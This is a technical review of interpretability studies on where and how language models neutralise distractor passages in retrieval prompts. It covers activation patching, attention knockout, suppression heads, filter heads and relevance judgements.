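
h(i, l) is the residual stream at position *i* as it enters layer *l*. The attention output a(i, l) depends only on h(1, l), …, h(i, l), and the MLP output m(i, l) depends only on h(i, l) + a(i, l). Fixing h at every position of layer *l* therefore fixes the states entering every later layer and the logits, so the passage can influence the answer only through these layer-*l* states.

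Once the residual stream is fixed at all positions of any one layer, the passage therefore has no further effect on the output. This is true of any passage, including a distractor that has completely misled the model. Patching the input to the first layer, for example, is equivalent to replacing the prompt. Full recovery from a whole-layer patch is a useful check on the code, but it is not evidence that the model has neutralised the distractor.

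A screening-off result is informative only if the set S leaves out some positions or components. Suppose S contains the question's tokens and the final position at layer 20, but not the passage's own tokens, and it screens off the passage. Then nothing that later layers read from the passage affects the answer, so the reading that matters is over by layer 20. But "Lindqvist" may already have reached the final position by then.

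If a distractor is neutralised so that the logit difference is the same in both runs, and Y is that difference, the equation holds even when S is empty, because there is no effect to screen off. It helps to choose an intermediate outcome as Y instead, such as the vector at the final position at layer 20. If that vector is the same in both runs while the question's vectors at layer 12 differ, the distractor's influence probably stopped at the question.

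### Why the effect fades at the passage's tokens

The effect of patching a document's tokens has to reach zero by the last layer, whether or not the model filters the document out. Patching maps often show a strong effect at these tokens in early layers that later fades, but this pattern alone doesn't show filtering.

A passage token's state at layer *l* can influence the final position only through attention in the remaining layers. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2024), in *Attend First, Consolidate Later*, note that a transformer layer takes in earlier tokens only through their keys and values. The state's influence must therefore end once no keys or values remain to be computed. In the earlier example of patching at the "Lindqvist" token, recovery faded because information about the name had already reached later positions, not because the model had filtered anything out.

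Ben-Artzy and Schwartz show that the effect of replacing a word's hidden state fades in later layers, even for the most important word in the prompt. They asked three models for the capitals of countries, and at a chosen layer replaced the hidden state for "Italy" with the one for "France" from another prompt. In the lower layers, the swap changed the answer from "Rome" to "Paris". In roughly the top third of the layers, it made no difference. The answer "Rome" depended on the word "Italy", so the lack of effect in the top layers can't mean that the models didn't use it.

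Their other experiments replaced the states of all tokens before the current one with random vectors of the same length, or froze those states at one layer and used them for all later layers. On the capitals questions, the models kept their normal accuracy when the random vectors came in about the top 30% of layers, or when the freezing began about halfway up. The results varied more on SQuAD, where the answer has to come from a paragraph in the prompt:

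- Llama2-7B matched its normal accuracy with freezing from layer 20 of 32, and with random vectors from layers 25 to 27.
- Yi-6B matched it with freezing from layer 25, but never fully recovered with random vectors.
- Mistral-7B matched it only with freezing from layer 30.

A fourth model, Llemma-7B, tolerated random vectors only in the top 10% of layers when computing single-digit sums. The layer at which earlier tokens stop mattering therefore depends on the model and the task, so a fade at layer 20 is hard to interpret without a comparison.

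The fade also appears in work unrelated to distractors. *Represented but misread* (2026) exchanged internal states between two versions of a model, before and after further training, as they processed the same text. From layer 14 onward, exchanging the states at the text's positions had no effect, and the positions after the text carried the difference between the two versions.

A better comparison is possible because the vectors at the Library passage are the same whichever question follows. The passage is a distractor when the question is about the Observatory, but the gold passage when it is about the Library. An experimenter could run both questions and measure how much the passage's states change the final position's vector at each layer. If the effect were much weaker for the Observatory question from the earliest layers, the later tokens would be taking information from the passage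 selectively. A decline towards zero under both questions would not show that the model treats distractors differently from gold passages.

### Layers that reuse keys and values

Gemma-4-E4B departs from the standard design because its last 18 layers reuse keys and values from earlier layers, as You et al. note. Patching the passage's tokens in those last layers has no effect, but the final position can still read the passage there through the stored keys and values. The map can therefore show zero at layers where the model is still reading the passage.

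This also undermines the whole-layer argument. If an experimenter fixes the residual stream at every position of layer 30, the later layers still use keys and values that the model computed from the original passage. The patch blocks the passage's influence on those layers only if it also replaces these keys and values. Attention knockout is a safer test in such a model because it blocks the attention scores in the layer where the model attends to the passage.

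### When there is no loss to recover

Recovery isn't a useful measure when a model ignores a distractor, because its denominator, the loss the distractor causes, is close to zero. Measuring accuracy instead of logits doesn't help. Kukreja and colleagues define recovery as the percentage of the distractor-induced accuracy loss that an intervention restores. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly without distractors, and distractors turn 10 of those 80 answers wrong. An intervention that corrects 6 of the 10 has a recovery of 60%. The other 70 questions, where the model neutralised the distractor, don't enter the calculation.

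Using absolute effects avoids the division, but the total effect can still be near zero because two large effects cancel. Comparing a component's direct effect with its total effect addresses this problem. McGrath and colleagues define the total effect of a change as its effect on the output when everything downstream can change in response, and the direct effect as its effect when all other components are held at their original values. Only components that write to the final position can have a direct effect on the answer, because anything at an earlier position has to pass through an attention head first.

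In the Halden example, whose figures are invented, suppose a head at layer 18 copies "Lindqvist" to the final position. The experimenter runs the distractor prompt three times, so that any later component that attends to the name can still access it.

| Layer-18 head | Later components | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Distractor-run output | Distractor-run values | 5.8 |
| Clean-run output | Free to recompute | 6.0 |
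| Clean-run output | Held at distractor-run values | 7.8 |

The total effect of the head's distractor output is 5.8 − 6.0 = −0.2, which looks negligible. Its direct effect is 5.8 − 7.8 = −2.0, so later components offset 1.8 of the 2.0 points. If the head had ignored the passage, both effects would be near zero. Direct logit attribution gives nearly the same direct effect without the third run, if the final normalisation is held constant.

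The 1.8 points don't yet prove that the model was cancelling the distractor. McGrath and colleagues illustrate the problem with a toy model, y = x + f, in which changing x leaves y the same. In erasure, f always equals −x. In self-repair, f is normally zero and supplies the missing amount only after someone removes x. In the Halden example, a later head is cancelling the distractor if it writes 1.8 points against "Lindqvist" in the untouched distractor run and stops when the experimenter cleans the layer-18 head. It is a backup for the layer-18 head if it writes nothing in the untouched run and begins to support "Lindqvist" after the patch. Both cases give the same difference between direct and total effect, so the experimenter has to check the later head's output in both runs.

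### Disabling the suspected suppressor

The most direct test of cancellation is to disable the component that seems to be responsible. If a head at layer 25 offsets the 1.8 points, replacing its output with its average over many prompts should lower the logit difference from 5.8 to about 4.0 in the distractor run and change it little in the clean run. A drop in both runs would suggest that the head supports "Varga" with or without the distractor. A small drop in the distractor run is harder to interpret, because other components may compensate for the missing head.

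Disabling heads can also show whether suppression exists when nobody knows where to look for it. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) took models of 160 million, 410 million and 1 billion parameters and, one head at a time, replaced each attention head's output with its average. The models had to predict one name while another name appeared twice in the prompt. In each model, the researchers selected the head whose replacement most weakened the preference for the correct name. From the final position, the selected heads put an average of 93%, 34% and 53% of their attention on the second occurrence of the repeated name.

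This kind of suppression has a drawback that doesn't show up in accuracy on ordinary distractors. *EXCISE* (2026), a study of medical multiple-choice questions, added a sentence that pointed to one of the options, then either masked a fixed set of heads associated with distraction or blocked all later tokens from attending to the sentence. The table gives accuracy averaged over four models.

| Intervention | Sentence points to a wrong option | Sentence points to the correct option |
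|---|---|---|
| None | 40.8% | 78.5% |
| Mask selected heads | 58.8% | 32.9% |
| Block attention to the sentence | 64.4% | 65.0% |

The second column shows that the masked models were avoiding whichever option the sentence pointed to, though masking the heads looks like a partial success from the first column alone. Blocking attention to the sentence gave almost the same accuracy in both cases, as we would expect if the models were ignoring it.

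The same control would work for a model that neutralises a distractor on its own, without any intervention. In the Halden prompt, the experimenter could change the Library passage to name Varga as the Library's designer. If the model ignores the passage, the score for "Varga" should stay about the same. If the model lowers the scores of names it picks up from this passage, the score should fall. Contextual entrainment might raise the score at the same time, so the experimenter would need to measure the copying head and the suspected suppressor separately.

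### Suppression mechanisms that might be involved

Researchers have found components that lower a word's score because it appeared earlier in the text. The best-described example is an attention head in layer 10 of GPT-2 small. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy et al., 2023) explains its behaviour with the prompt "All's fair in love and". Earlier components predict "love" again because the word is already in the context. The head detects this prediction, attends back to the earlier "love", and lowers its logit, which makes the correct word, "war", more likely.

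McDougall and colleagues tested this account on the head's weights as well as its behaviour. The weights show that, for 84.7% of tokens in the vocabulary, a token is among the ten the head suppresses most when it attends to that token. They then removed everything the head does except copy suppression, which accounted for 76.9% of the head's effect on the model's predictions on ordinary web text. Most of the head's effect on the model's errors came through the direct path to the logits, so direct logit attribution is a reasonable way to look for similar heads.

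Copy suppression could cancel a distractor's name, but in retrieval prompts the model also copies the correct answer from the context. If "Varga" is already the stronger prediction, a head that attends to the strongest copied prediction will probably suppress "Varga" more than "Lindqvist". McDougall and colleagues use copy suppression to explain why earlier work found heads that systematically favoured the wrong answer. For the head to neutralise distractors, "Lindqvist" would have to be the stronger prediction when the head acts, or some other component would have to direct the head to the distractor passage.

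The MLPs in Chinchilla 7B raise a similar problem. McGrath and colleagues found that late MLPs often lower the score of the model's most likely next token, and lower it less when an attention layer that promoted the token has been ablated. This is a form of erasure, but when a model neutralises a distractor, its most likely token is usually the right answer, so the MLPs would be lowering the right answer's score rather than the distractor's. *Tracing Facts or Just Copies?* examines the related case where the context contradicts a fact the model learned in training. Its results suggest that the heads that promote the learned fact also work by general copy suppression, so their effect may not depend on the context being false.

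Suppression is more selective when a model has to list several answers. Yan and Jia (2025), in *Promote, Suppress, Iterate*, asked Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct for three cities in a country, three songs by an artist or three films with an actor. They analysed only lists with three correct answers, so their results describe successful suppression. From the middle layers on, the MLPs raised the scores of all three answers, including any the model had already given. From about layer 28, attention heads and MLPs lowered the scores of the answers already in the list.

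Most of this evidence is descriptive because it comes from converting attention and MLP outputs into token scores. Yan and Jia also used two causal methods. First, they added noise to the earlier answers and then restored clean activations. This changed the probability of the next answer by up to about 0.55, which confirms that those tokens affect the prediction. Second, they blocked the final position from attending to the earlier answers. The change in the MLPs' outputs indicated that late MLPs use those tokens both to suppress the old answers and to promote new ones. Blocking attention to an earlier answer can therefore remove helpful information along with the suppression.

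This is close to the cancelled route, because a candidate answer gains support at the final position before later components reduce it. However, the prompts contained no retrieved passages, and the suppressed words were correct answers that the model had just written. Avoiding a repeat only requires detecting that a word is already in the list, whereas rejecting "Lindqvist" requires connecting the name with the Library and the question with the Observatory.

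## How does a model pick out and use the passage that answers the question?

To answer "Varga", a model has to carry that name from the gold passage to the final position and give it a higher probability than "Lindqvist". The distractor's name could take the same path, so the route of a fact the model uses is the baseline for tracing a fact it ignores. Researchers have mostly traced this route in prompts with a single passage, which don't require the model to choose between passages.

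### Memory or passage?

The first causal-tracing studies of retrieval prompts tested whether a model still uses parametric knowledge when a passage states the answer. *From RAGs to rich parameters* (Wadhwa, Seetharaman and colleagues, 2024) examined Llama-2-7B and Phi-2 on 1,209 facts collected by Meng and colleagues, such as which city the Space Needle is in. For each fact, GPT-4 wrote a short passage that contained the answer exactly once.

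When the prompt had no passage, Wadhwa and colleagues corrupted the question's subject ("The Space Needle") and then restored clean MLP outputs. On 50 prompts with Llama-2, restoring these outputs at the subject's last token raised the answer's probability by 0.2 on average. When the prompt included a passage, they corrupted both the subject and the whole passage, and the same restoration raised the probability by only 0.0375. They called this a shortcut, in which the model takes the answer from the passage and makes little use of its memory. *Quantifying reliance on external information over parametric knowledge during Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Ghosh, Seetharaman and colleagues, 2024), by the same nine researchers, reports larger drops in this effect, about tenfold for Llama-2 and 35-fold for Phi-2.

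The size of the drop is doubtful because the two conditions corrupt different amounts of text. Patching one token may have less effect when the surrounding passage is still corrupted, regardless of how the model handles a normal prompt.

Attention knockout avoids this problem. With a passage in the prompt, blocking the final position from reading the question's subject lowered the answer's probability by less than 5% in both Llama-2 and Phi-2. Both papers also report larger drops of 20% for Llama-2 and 25% for Phi-2. Wadhwa and colleagues attribute these to blocking the answer's tokens in the passage, while Ghosh and colleagues attribute them to blocking the subject when there is no passage. Because the numbers are identical, one description is probably wrong.

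The model may be using its memory even if blocking the subject has only a small effect. When memory and the passage both supply the answer, the model can still copy it from the passage.

The question's subject also matters less in these prompts than it would with a distractor present, because when the only passage names a single answer, a model can copy it without checking what the passage is about. In the Halden prompt, by contrast, only the word "Observatory" in the question distinguishes the gold passage from the Library passage. If no information from that word reached the final position, even through other tokens, the model would have no basis for preferring one designer over the other.

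### The heads that copy the answer

Later interventions support the idea that models use different components to answer from a passage and from memory. *On Mechanistic Circuits for Extractive Question-Answering* (Basu, Morariu and colleagues, 2025), which shares Basu as an author with both shortcut papers, studied Vicuna-7B, Llama-3-8B and Phi-3. One set of prompts changed the answer in the passage to a similar one, such as New York instead of Seattle, so a model that gave the new answer must have read it there. Another set replaced the answer with something meaningless, such as a dash, which left the model to rely on memory.

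They then copied component outputs from a corrupted run into the clean run at the final position. For answers from the passage, replacing about ten attention heads brought the answer's average probability below 5%. For answers from memory, a comparable drop required replacing more than 30 heads, and the MLPs mattered more. The most important heads for the two kinds of answer overlapped little. The answers taken from the passage were false, which isolates the passage's contribution, but an ordinary gold passage often states something the model's memory also supports.

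One of the heads concentrated its attention on the answer's tokens in the passage and still attended strongly to them when the model answered from memory. High attention to "Lindqvist" would therefore not prove that the name affects the answer.

Retrieval heads are attention heads that copy tokens from the context into the output. *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic* (2026) uses the definition from Wu et al. (2024), under which the token that receives most of the head's attention must match the next token the model generates and must lie in the "needle", the part of the context that holds the requested information. *DySCO* (2026) reports that retrieval heads make up less than 5% of all heads. *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic* reports that different retrieval heads are active at different tokens, and that disabling the active ones lowers performance.

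The disabling experiments are causal, but the definition only describes what a head does. Under that definition, a head scores only for copying from the right place, so one that copied "Lindqvist" would score zero even if it copied it in exactly the same way as "Varga". Retrieval scores therefore can't show whether these heads reject distractors or sometimes act as intrusion heads.

### Which words make a passage relevant

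*Deciphering the Interplay of Parametric and Non-parametric Memory in Retrieval-augmented Language Models* (Farahani and Johansson, 2024) examines what leads a model to copy from a passage. The model studied is ATLAS, which was trained jointly with its retriever to answer questions. It is an encoder-decoder model, in which the encoder reads the question and passage and the decoder writes the answer. Every token in the encoder can attend to every other, so the question can affect how the encoder represents the passage's tokens whether it comes before or after them.

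The table shows how ATLAS answered "What is the capital of Sweden?" after reading different sentences.

| Passage | Kind | Answer | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| "In 1634, Stockholm became the official capital of Sweden." | Gold | Stockholm | 0.84 |
| "In 1634, Milan became the official capital of Sweden." | Counterfactual | Milan | 0.95 |
| "In 1634, Milan became the official capital of Italy." | Distractor | Stockholm | 0.64 |
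| "Milan became well-known since 1634." | Distractor | Stockholm | 0.67 |
| "Milan became well-known in Sweden since 1634." | Distractor | Milan | 0.98 |

Neither the sentence about Italy nor the one about Milan's fame in Sweden answers the question, but ATLAS neutralised the first and was misled by the second. This suggests that having the right subject can be enough for ATLAS to copy from a passage.

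Farahani and Johansson used template sentences and kept only questions that ATLAS answered correctly both with and without a passage. They first patched states between two passages that differed only in the object, the word that gives the answer. Patching the object's tokens had by far the largest effect, and patching other tokens had close to none. The design partly guarantees this result, because the other tokens' states could differ between the passages only through information from the object.

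The second experiment is more informative about relevance. Farahani and Johansson used a passage containing a false answer and added noise either to the subject or to the words that state the relation, such as "the capital of". They measured how much more ATLAS favoured the passage's answer when those words were intact. The two kinds of noise had similar effects. Restoring clean states had the largest effect at the subject and relation tokens in early layers, and the effect moved towards the object in later layers. Farahani and Johansson interpret this as the model checking whether the passage is relevant and then extracting the answer. When the documents came from ATLAS's own retriever, the object again had the largest effect in the first experiment, and the subject mattered in the second.

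This is causal evidence that the words around an answer help determine whether ATLAS copies it. But noise makes the subject unreadable, while a distractor usually has a clear subject that is wrong. Farahani and Johansson also note that ATLAS was trained on passages of varying quality, so a model without that training may behave differently.

### Filter heads

When the question comes last, a standard decoder has to select the relevant passage at the question's tokens or the final position. In *LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads*, Sharma, Rogers and colleagues (2025) found attention heads in Llama-70B that select items from lists in this way, and called them filter heads. A typical prompt lists several objects and then asks for the fruit. At the final position, these heads, which are in the middle of the model's 80 layers, attend mainly to the fruit.

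Such a head's attention depends on its query at the final position and its keys at the items. The main experiment moves only the query:

1. Source run: give the model a list and ask for the fruit. Save the head's query at the final position.
2. Destination run: give it a different list, which also contains a fruit, and ask for the vehicle. The head attends to the vehicle.
3. Patched run: repeat the destination run with the saved query. The head's score for item *j* is now z(j) = q(source) · k(destination, j) / √d.

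In the patched run, the head attends to the fruit in the new list. The two lists share no items, so the query can't have just carried over the answer. The query seems to encode the condition "is a fruit", which the head then compares with the items in the new list. The transfer still worked in 80% of cases when the source list contained no item that met the condition.

Patching a single head often did not change the model's answer because other heads counteracted the patch. Sharma and colleagues therefore searched for a group of heads that together redirected the answer, and found 79 for this task. When all 79 were patched, the model preferred the item that met the source condition 86.3% of the time. The rate was still close to 80% when the list contained seven non-matching items.

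They also swapped the keys of the fruit and an unrelated item while patching the query, and the model chose the unrelated item in 78% of cases. To test whether the model needs filter heads, they restricted what these heads could read from the final position to a marker at the start of the prompt. On questions that the intact model always answered correctly, accuracy fell to 22.5%, compared with 99.6% when randomly chosen heads were restricted in the same way. Accuracy at counting the matching items fell only to 89.8%, so counting hardly depended on filter heads.

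Filter heads are a good candidate for how a model ignores a distractor by selection. They attend little to an item that fails the condition, so they pass little of it to the final position, and no later component has to cancel it. This would be the "never read" route, at least for these heads. Other heads may still read the rejected items. The tests by Sharma and colleagues used only questions that the model answered correctly, so they cover only successful selection. They also measured only which item ranked highest, so they could have missed some increase in a rejected item's probability.

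### Why list items are not passages

A model can use parametric knowledge to supply the fact that an apple is a fruit at the word itself, whatever list the word appears in. But it has to learn from the passage that the name "Lindqvist" is linked to the Halden Library. Filter heads transferred less well when the property was less closely tied to the word. The 79 heads redirected the answer in 83.6% of cases for people's professions, 57.6% for the countries of landmarks, 50.4% for nationalities and 4.1% for rhymes. Adding text that prompted the model to recall the relevant facts improved the rate by about 10 points for landmarks and nationalities.

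Word order also makes the answer harder to find when the name comes before the building, as in the gold passage "Ruth Varga designed the Halden Observatory". The key at "Varga" can't contain anything about the Observatory, but the vector at "Observatory" can include the name because that token can attend back to it. A filter head would have to select the "Observatory" position, or the model would need another step to find the name.

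Distractors also resemble gold passages more closely than buses resemble fruit. A query for "designer of a Halden building" would match both names, so the query would have to specify the Observatory.

The model uses a different method when the question comes before the list. In that order, transferring the query had almost no effect. Sharma and colleagues suspected that the model marks each item as a match or non-match while reading it. To test this, they took an item's states from a run in which that item was the right answer and put them into a run with a different question. They also replaced the other items' states so that none carried the mark. When they patched the final tokens in early to middle layers, the model chose the marked item, even though neither question involved in that patch asked for it. The same procedure had little effect when the question came last. Placing the question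 first in a retrieval prompt might therefore move neutralisation to the distractor's own tokens.

### Where a relevance judgement forms

The relevance experiments by Liu and colleagues used whole passages, with the document first in the prompt, then the query, then the instruction to reply "yes" or "no". On 100 queries from MS MARCO, a collection of search queries with human-labelled passages, the important positions in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct changed with depth:

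- The document's tokens mattered in early layers. When the prompt asked the model to compare two documents, patching the very first MLP at these tokens recovered 64% of the effect.
- The tokens of the query and the instruction mattered most in the middle layers.
- From layer 15 onward, effects at all these positions approached zero and the final position took over. Patching the attention output there at layer 15 recovered 35% when the prompt contained one document.

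The fade at the document's tokens would occur with or without filtering. The rise at layer 15 is more informative because it shows that attention moves a substantial part of the verdict to the final position. Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B showed a similar progression.

A few heads in layers 8 and 10 seem to compare the query with the document. Patching only their attention from the query's tokens to the document had effects similar to patching their whole output at the query. But the strongest of them recovered only about 10%, so the comparison probably involves many components.

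Liu and colleagues then replaced the output of each selected head with its average over a relevant and an irrelevant document for the same query, which removes the information that distinguishes the two documents. The table gives F1 scores, which measure classification quality. Random guessing scores about 0.5.

| Heads replaced | F1 score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.91 |
| 80 random heads | 0.91 |
| Top 20 at the document | 0.90 |
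| Top 20 at the query | 0.81 |
| Top 20 at the instruction | 0.78 |
| Top 20 at the final position | 0.55 |
| All four groups | 0.47 |

Less than a tenth of the heads are therefore necessary for the verdict. This test appears to reuse the queries that Liu and colleagues used to select the heads, but they ran a second test on another dataset. The model reranked BM25's results in that test, and replacing all four groups removed its entire improvement over the original ranking. They did not test whether a model also needs these heads to ignore an irrelevant document while answering a question.

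### Working backwards from the answer

Another approach starts with a finished answer and looks for the sentence that produced it. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Attributing Response to Context*, delete one sentence at a time and measure how much the model's predictions for the same answer change. Their method, ARC-JSD, gives sentence *c* the score

JSD(c) = Σ JSD[P(r(j) | full context), P(r(j) | context without c)], summing over the answer's tokens *j*.

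The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) measures the difference between two probability distributions and is zero when they are identical. The method treats the sentence with the highest score as the source. On MuSiQue, where the context averaged 94 sentences, it identified the right sentence for 76.8% of Qwen2-7B's answers. An earlier method that needs 256 runs per answer reached 60.3%.

Deleting a sentence is an intervention on the prompt, so the score is causal evidence about that sentence, but it doesn't show where the effect occurs. A score near zero would be a useful sign of neutralisation. It would be a stricter test than an unchanged answer because it also requires the other tokens' probabilities to stay the same. However, Li and colleagues concentrate on the highest-scoring sentences.

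To find the heads and MLPs involved, Li and colleagues apply the logit lens to each component's output with and without the top sentence, then rank the components by the difference. The largest differences tend to be in the middle and upper layers. Like direct logit attribution, this ranking is descriptive and can miss indirect effects. In one check, masking the ten top-ranked heads shifted the model's predictions by 2.23 on average, against 1.53 for ten random heads. This is weak evidence, because the random result had a spread of ±0.76. For a second check, they report rank correlations between 6.65 and 8.06, although a correlation can't exceed 1. They acknowledge that they have not tested whether targeted changes to these heads can steer the model.

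In *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails*, Guo, Lin and colleagues (2026) compared 500 correct and 500 incorrect answers from Llama-3-8B-Instruct on each of three multi-step question sets. They built an attribution graph for every answer, in which the nodes are token positions at each layer and the links estimate how much one node contributes to another. The graphs for correct answers had longer paths, denser connections and less dependence on a single node. They also showed more activity in roughly layers 8 to 18, while incorrect answers relied more on early layers.

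A further 667 questions had both supporting and non-supporting passages in their prompts. More of the attribution ran between the question's tokens when the model answered correctly, especially in the first eight layers, while more ran from the question to parts of the answer that matched the retrieved text when it failed. Guo and colleagues conclude that failures arise when the model draws on text that looks relevant before it has processed the question properly.

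The graphs don't establish this. The right and wrong answers belong to different questions, and a harder question could produce both the error and the unusual graph. The method also fixes the attention weights at their original values, so it can't explain why a head attended to one passage and not another.

Guo and colleagues followed the analysis with an intervention on the 667 questions. In early layers, they multiplied attention among the question's tokens by 1.5 and attention to the retrieved passages by 0.5. In later layers, they multiplied attention between the question and the generated text by 1.5. Accuracy rose from 56.5% to 61.6%, a net gain of about 34 questions. Attention in these layers therefore affects how accurately the model answers when given mixed passages. But the test applied all three changes together and compared them only with the unmodified model, so it can't show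 which change helped, or whether the correct answers in the original runs depended on the same mechanism.

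## At which layers and token positions does a distractor act?

Two studies, one using unrelated sentences as distractors and the other using images, blocked attention to the distractors at different depths of a model. In both, the distractors did most of their harm in roughly the first two thirds of the layers. The distractors seem to act mainly by changing the states of other tokens in the prompt. A third study applied patching to replaced and misspelt words, and a fourth used whole retrieved passages but compared internal states without intervening on them.

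### Reading a word before its meaning is settled

In *Racing Thoughts*, Lepori, Mozer and Ghandeharioun (2024) gave Gemma-2-9b prompts such as "I am holding a fishing rod. I see a bank." and asked "Is it a geographical feature?" The first sentence is a cue to which kind of bank is meant. The distractors were up to five random sentences from Wikipedia, placed before or after the cue. Each prompt also had a second question with the opposite answer ("Is it a financial institution?"). The model had to answer both correctly, so guessing would succeed 25% of the time. In two further sets of prompts, the cue stated that a country had renamed its capital or showed whether a person in some profession was a man or a woman. Accuracy fell sharply on all three sets as the number of distractors grew.

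Lepori and colleagues chose the number and placement of distractors for their interventions to bring accuracy as close as possible to 50%. They got 50.0% for ambiguous words and 49.0% for capitals, but no closer than 85.0% for professions. They then used attention knockout, in blocks of five layers, to stop all other tokens from attending to the distractor sentences. Blocking attention in the early layers raised accuracy on all three sets, but blocking it from about halfway up the model made no difference.

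Blocking attention to the cue lowered accuracy in the early layers but had no effect in the second half. Because the model needs the cue to answer, the lack of a late effect suggests that it has already read the cue by then, not that it filters the text. Blocking attention (knockout) is better evidence of this than a fading effect from patching passage tokens, because it would show if the final position were still reading from the text in the last few layers.

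Lepori and colleagues explain the errors as a race between two processes:

1. The word "bank" takes in the cue about fishing, which requires several layers.
2. The question's tokens read the state at "bank", mostly in the middle layers.

If the second process happens before the first has finished, the question's tokens pick up an unsettled or wrong meaning. Any improvement at "bank" after that comes too late to affect the answer. On this account, distractors do harm by delaying the first process.

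Part of the evidence is descriptive. The researchers copied the state of an ambiguous word into a new prompt and asked the model to describe it. For "bow" meaning a ribbon, the states from layers 0 and 6 produced descriptions of a bow and arrow, and the state from layer 8 produced a description of a decorative knot. Across the ambiguous words, the right meaning tended to appear in later layers when the prompt contained distractors. The logit lens showed a difference between right and wrong answers at the final position from about layer 20, close to where blocking attention stopped having an effect.

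Two patching tests provide causal evidence. The first replaced the state at the ambiguous word with the state from the same prompt without distractors. The second took the state from a later layer of the distractor prompt and inserted it at an earlier layer. Both patches raised accuracy. The second tests the timing account more directly, because it adds no information from a clean prompt and only makes a state available sooner. Holding that state fixed through the layers in between gave similar results, so the gain doesn't seem to depend on processing the state twice.

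These gains are easy to overstate, because Lepori and colleagues counted a pair of questions as solved if any of the layers they tried gave two correct answers. For ambiguous words, this search raised accuracy by more than 30 points, which was more than any single combination of layers achieved. Random noise improved accuracy far less, even with 20 attempts per layer. But the noise had a spread of only 1% or 5% of the original values, probably a much smaller disturbance than replacing the whole state.

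The account suggests also tracing the gold passage's own tokens in retrieval prompts. If the Halden Library passage comes first, the tokens of the Observatory passage can attend to it, which may delay the link between "Varga" and "Observatory". If the Library passage comes second, it can't affect the gold passage's states, so any harm must arise at the question's tokens or the final position. Comparing the two orders could show how much harm passes through the gold passage. The attention test by Lepori and colleagues can't separate these routes, because it blocked attention from all other tokens to the distractors at once.

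Blocking attention and patching gave similar results in Llama-2-13b. In Gemma-2-2b, which has 26 layers, the distractors stopped having an effect around layer 10, compared with layer 20 in the larger Gemma model. Relative depth may therefore be a better guide than layer number to where distractors stop having an effect. These results don't cover distractors that offer a rival answer, because the distractors tested were random sentences unrelated to the yes-or-no questions.

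### From a changed word to the final position

*Spontaneous Context Restoration* (Garg and Beck, 2026) traces the effect of damaged text through a much simpler model, a ten-layer transformer with attention heads but no MLPs. Garg and Beck trained it to continue arithmetic sequences such as 46, 47, 49, 52. At test time they replaced some of the numbers, for example with zeros, and checked whether the model still predicted the right continuation.

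They patched clean states into the damaged run, first at all the replaced positions and then separately at all the others. They measured the average change in the correct answer's logit per position, ignoring its sign. At layer 0, patching a replaced position had about 20 times the effect of patching an unreplaced one. By layers 3 to 4, patching an unreplaced position had the larger effect, and patching a replaced one had almost none. In the late layers, nearly all of the effect came from patching the final position, which had 17 times the average effect of the other unreplaced positions.

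The fall at the replaced positions would happen however the model handled them. The rise elsewhere is more informative because it shows where the influence went. The reversal remained when Garg and Beck left out the final position, so tokens in between must have carried some of the influence. No single layer seemed indispensable. With 30% of the numbers replaced, the model was right 67.0% of the time, and forcing all eight heads in one layer to spread their attention evenly lowered this to 65.0%. The 65.0% is an average over the ten layers, though, and could hide one layer that mattered much more.

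A similar reversal appeared in five pretrained models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, on questions about science, common sense and short reading passages. The layer at which it occurred varied with the task. Garg and Beck patched only every fifth layer and the second-to-last one in these models, so they could locate the reversal only roughly.

The pretrained models' patching results cover replaced and misspelt words, not distractors. Replacement turned "George wants to warm his hands quickly" into "an wants to warm or a the". Garg and Beck also inserted irrelevant sentences such as "Dolphins jump water", but excluded these prompts from patching because insertion breaks the token alignment that patching needs. Replacing a word removes information that the model may need, whereas a distractor adds text and leaves that information in place, so it could act at different layers or token positions.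 Inserted sentences also reduced accuracy the least of the four types of corruption.

Another limitation is that the patching results don't separate inputs the model handled correctly from those it got wrong. The measure also ignores the sign of the change, so it doesn't distinguish patches that help from patches that hurt.

Garg and Beck compared the final position's states in clean and damaged runs using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. In the ten-layer model, the similarity stayed at about 0.95 when the answer was right and fell to about 0.40 by the last layer when it was wrong. In the pretrained models, however, inserting irrelevant sentences often left the states similarly close to the clean ones for both right and wrong answers. A final state that resembles the clean one is therefore weak evidence that a model has neutralised a distractor.

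### Whole retrieved passages

*How Retrieved Context Shapes Internal Representations in RAG* (Yeh and Li, 2026) uses the prompts closest to ordinary retrieval. Yeh and Li took 200 questions from each of four question sets and gave three models one document at a time. Relevant documents contained or supported the answer, distracting documents resembled the question without supporting the answer, and random documents came from the search results for another question. The distracting group also included documents that contradict the correct answer, so it mixes distractors with counterfactual passages.

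At each layer they recorded the vector at the final position. They then used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most, to plot the vectors in two dimensions. For Llama4-17B, which has 48 layers, on trivia questions, the plots showed the following:

- At layer 12, prompts with all three types of document overlapped.
- By layer 23, prompts with random documents formed a separate group.
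- Prompts with relevant and distracting documents stayed mixed until about layer 35, and separated only partly after that.
- After layer 35, the states for relevant documents moved towards those for the question alone, and they were close by layer 46.

Yeh and Li conclude that models detect an obvious mismatch fairly early but need much deeper processing to tell a useful document from a merely similar one. The Halden Library passage would be one of the hard cases.

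This evidence is correlational, because the researchers observed the states without changing them. The random documents may form a separate group because the model is about to refuse. With a random document in the prompt, the instruction-tuned Gemma3-27B declined to answer 97.6% of the trivia questions that it could answer without one. The base version declined 3.8%, and its states showed little such separation. An experimenter could test whether the difference at layer 23 affects the answer by inserting the final position's state from a random-document run into a run with a relevant document. If the model then refused, the inserted state would have caused the refusal.

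Overlap in a plot is weak evidence too, because two dimensions leave out most of the information in the vector. Garg and Beck trained linear classifiers on the whole vector at the final position, and these distinguished damaged prompts from clean ones almost perfectly, even at layer 0. That result is an average that includes prompts with inserted sentences. Yeh and Li trained classifiers on 16 dimensions. In an early layer, these distinguished relevant from random documents with 49% to 77% accuracy, depending on the model and question set, so some of the difference was already present. None of the reported classifiers compared relevant documents with distracting ones, so the claim that these separate late rests on the plots.

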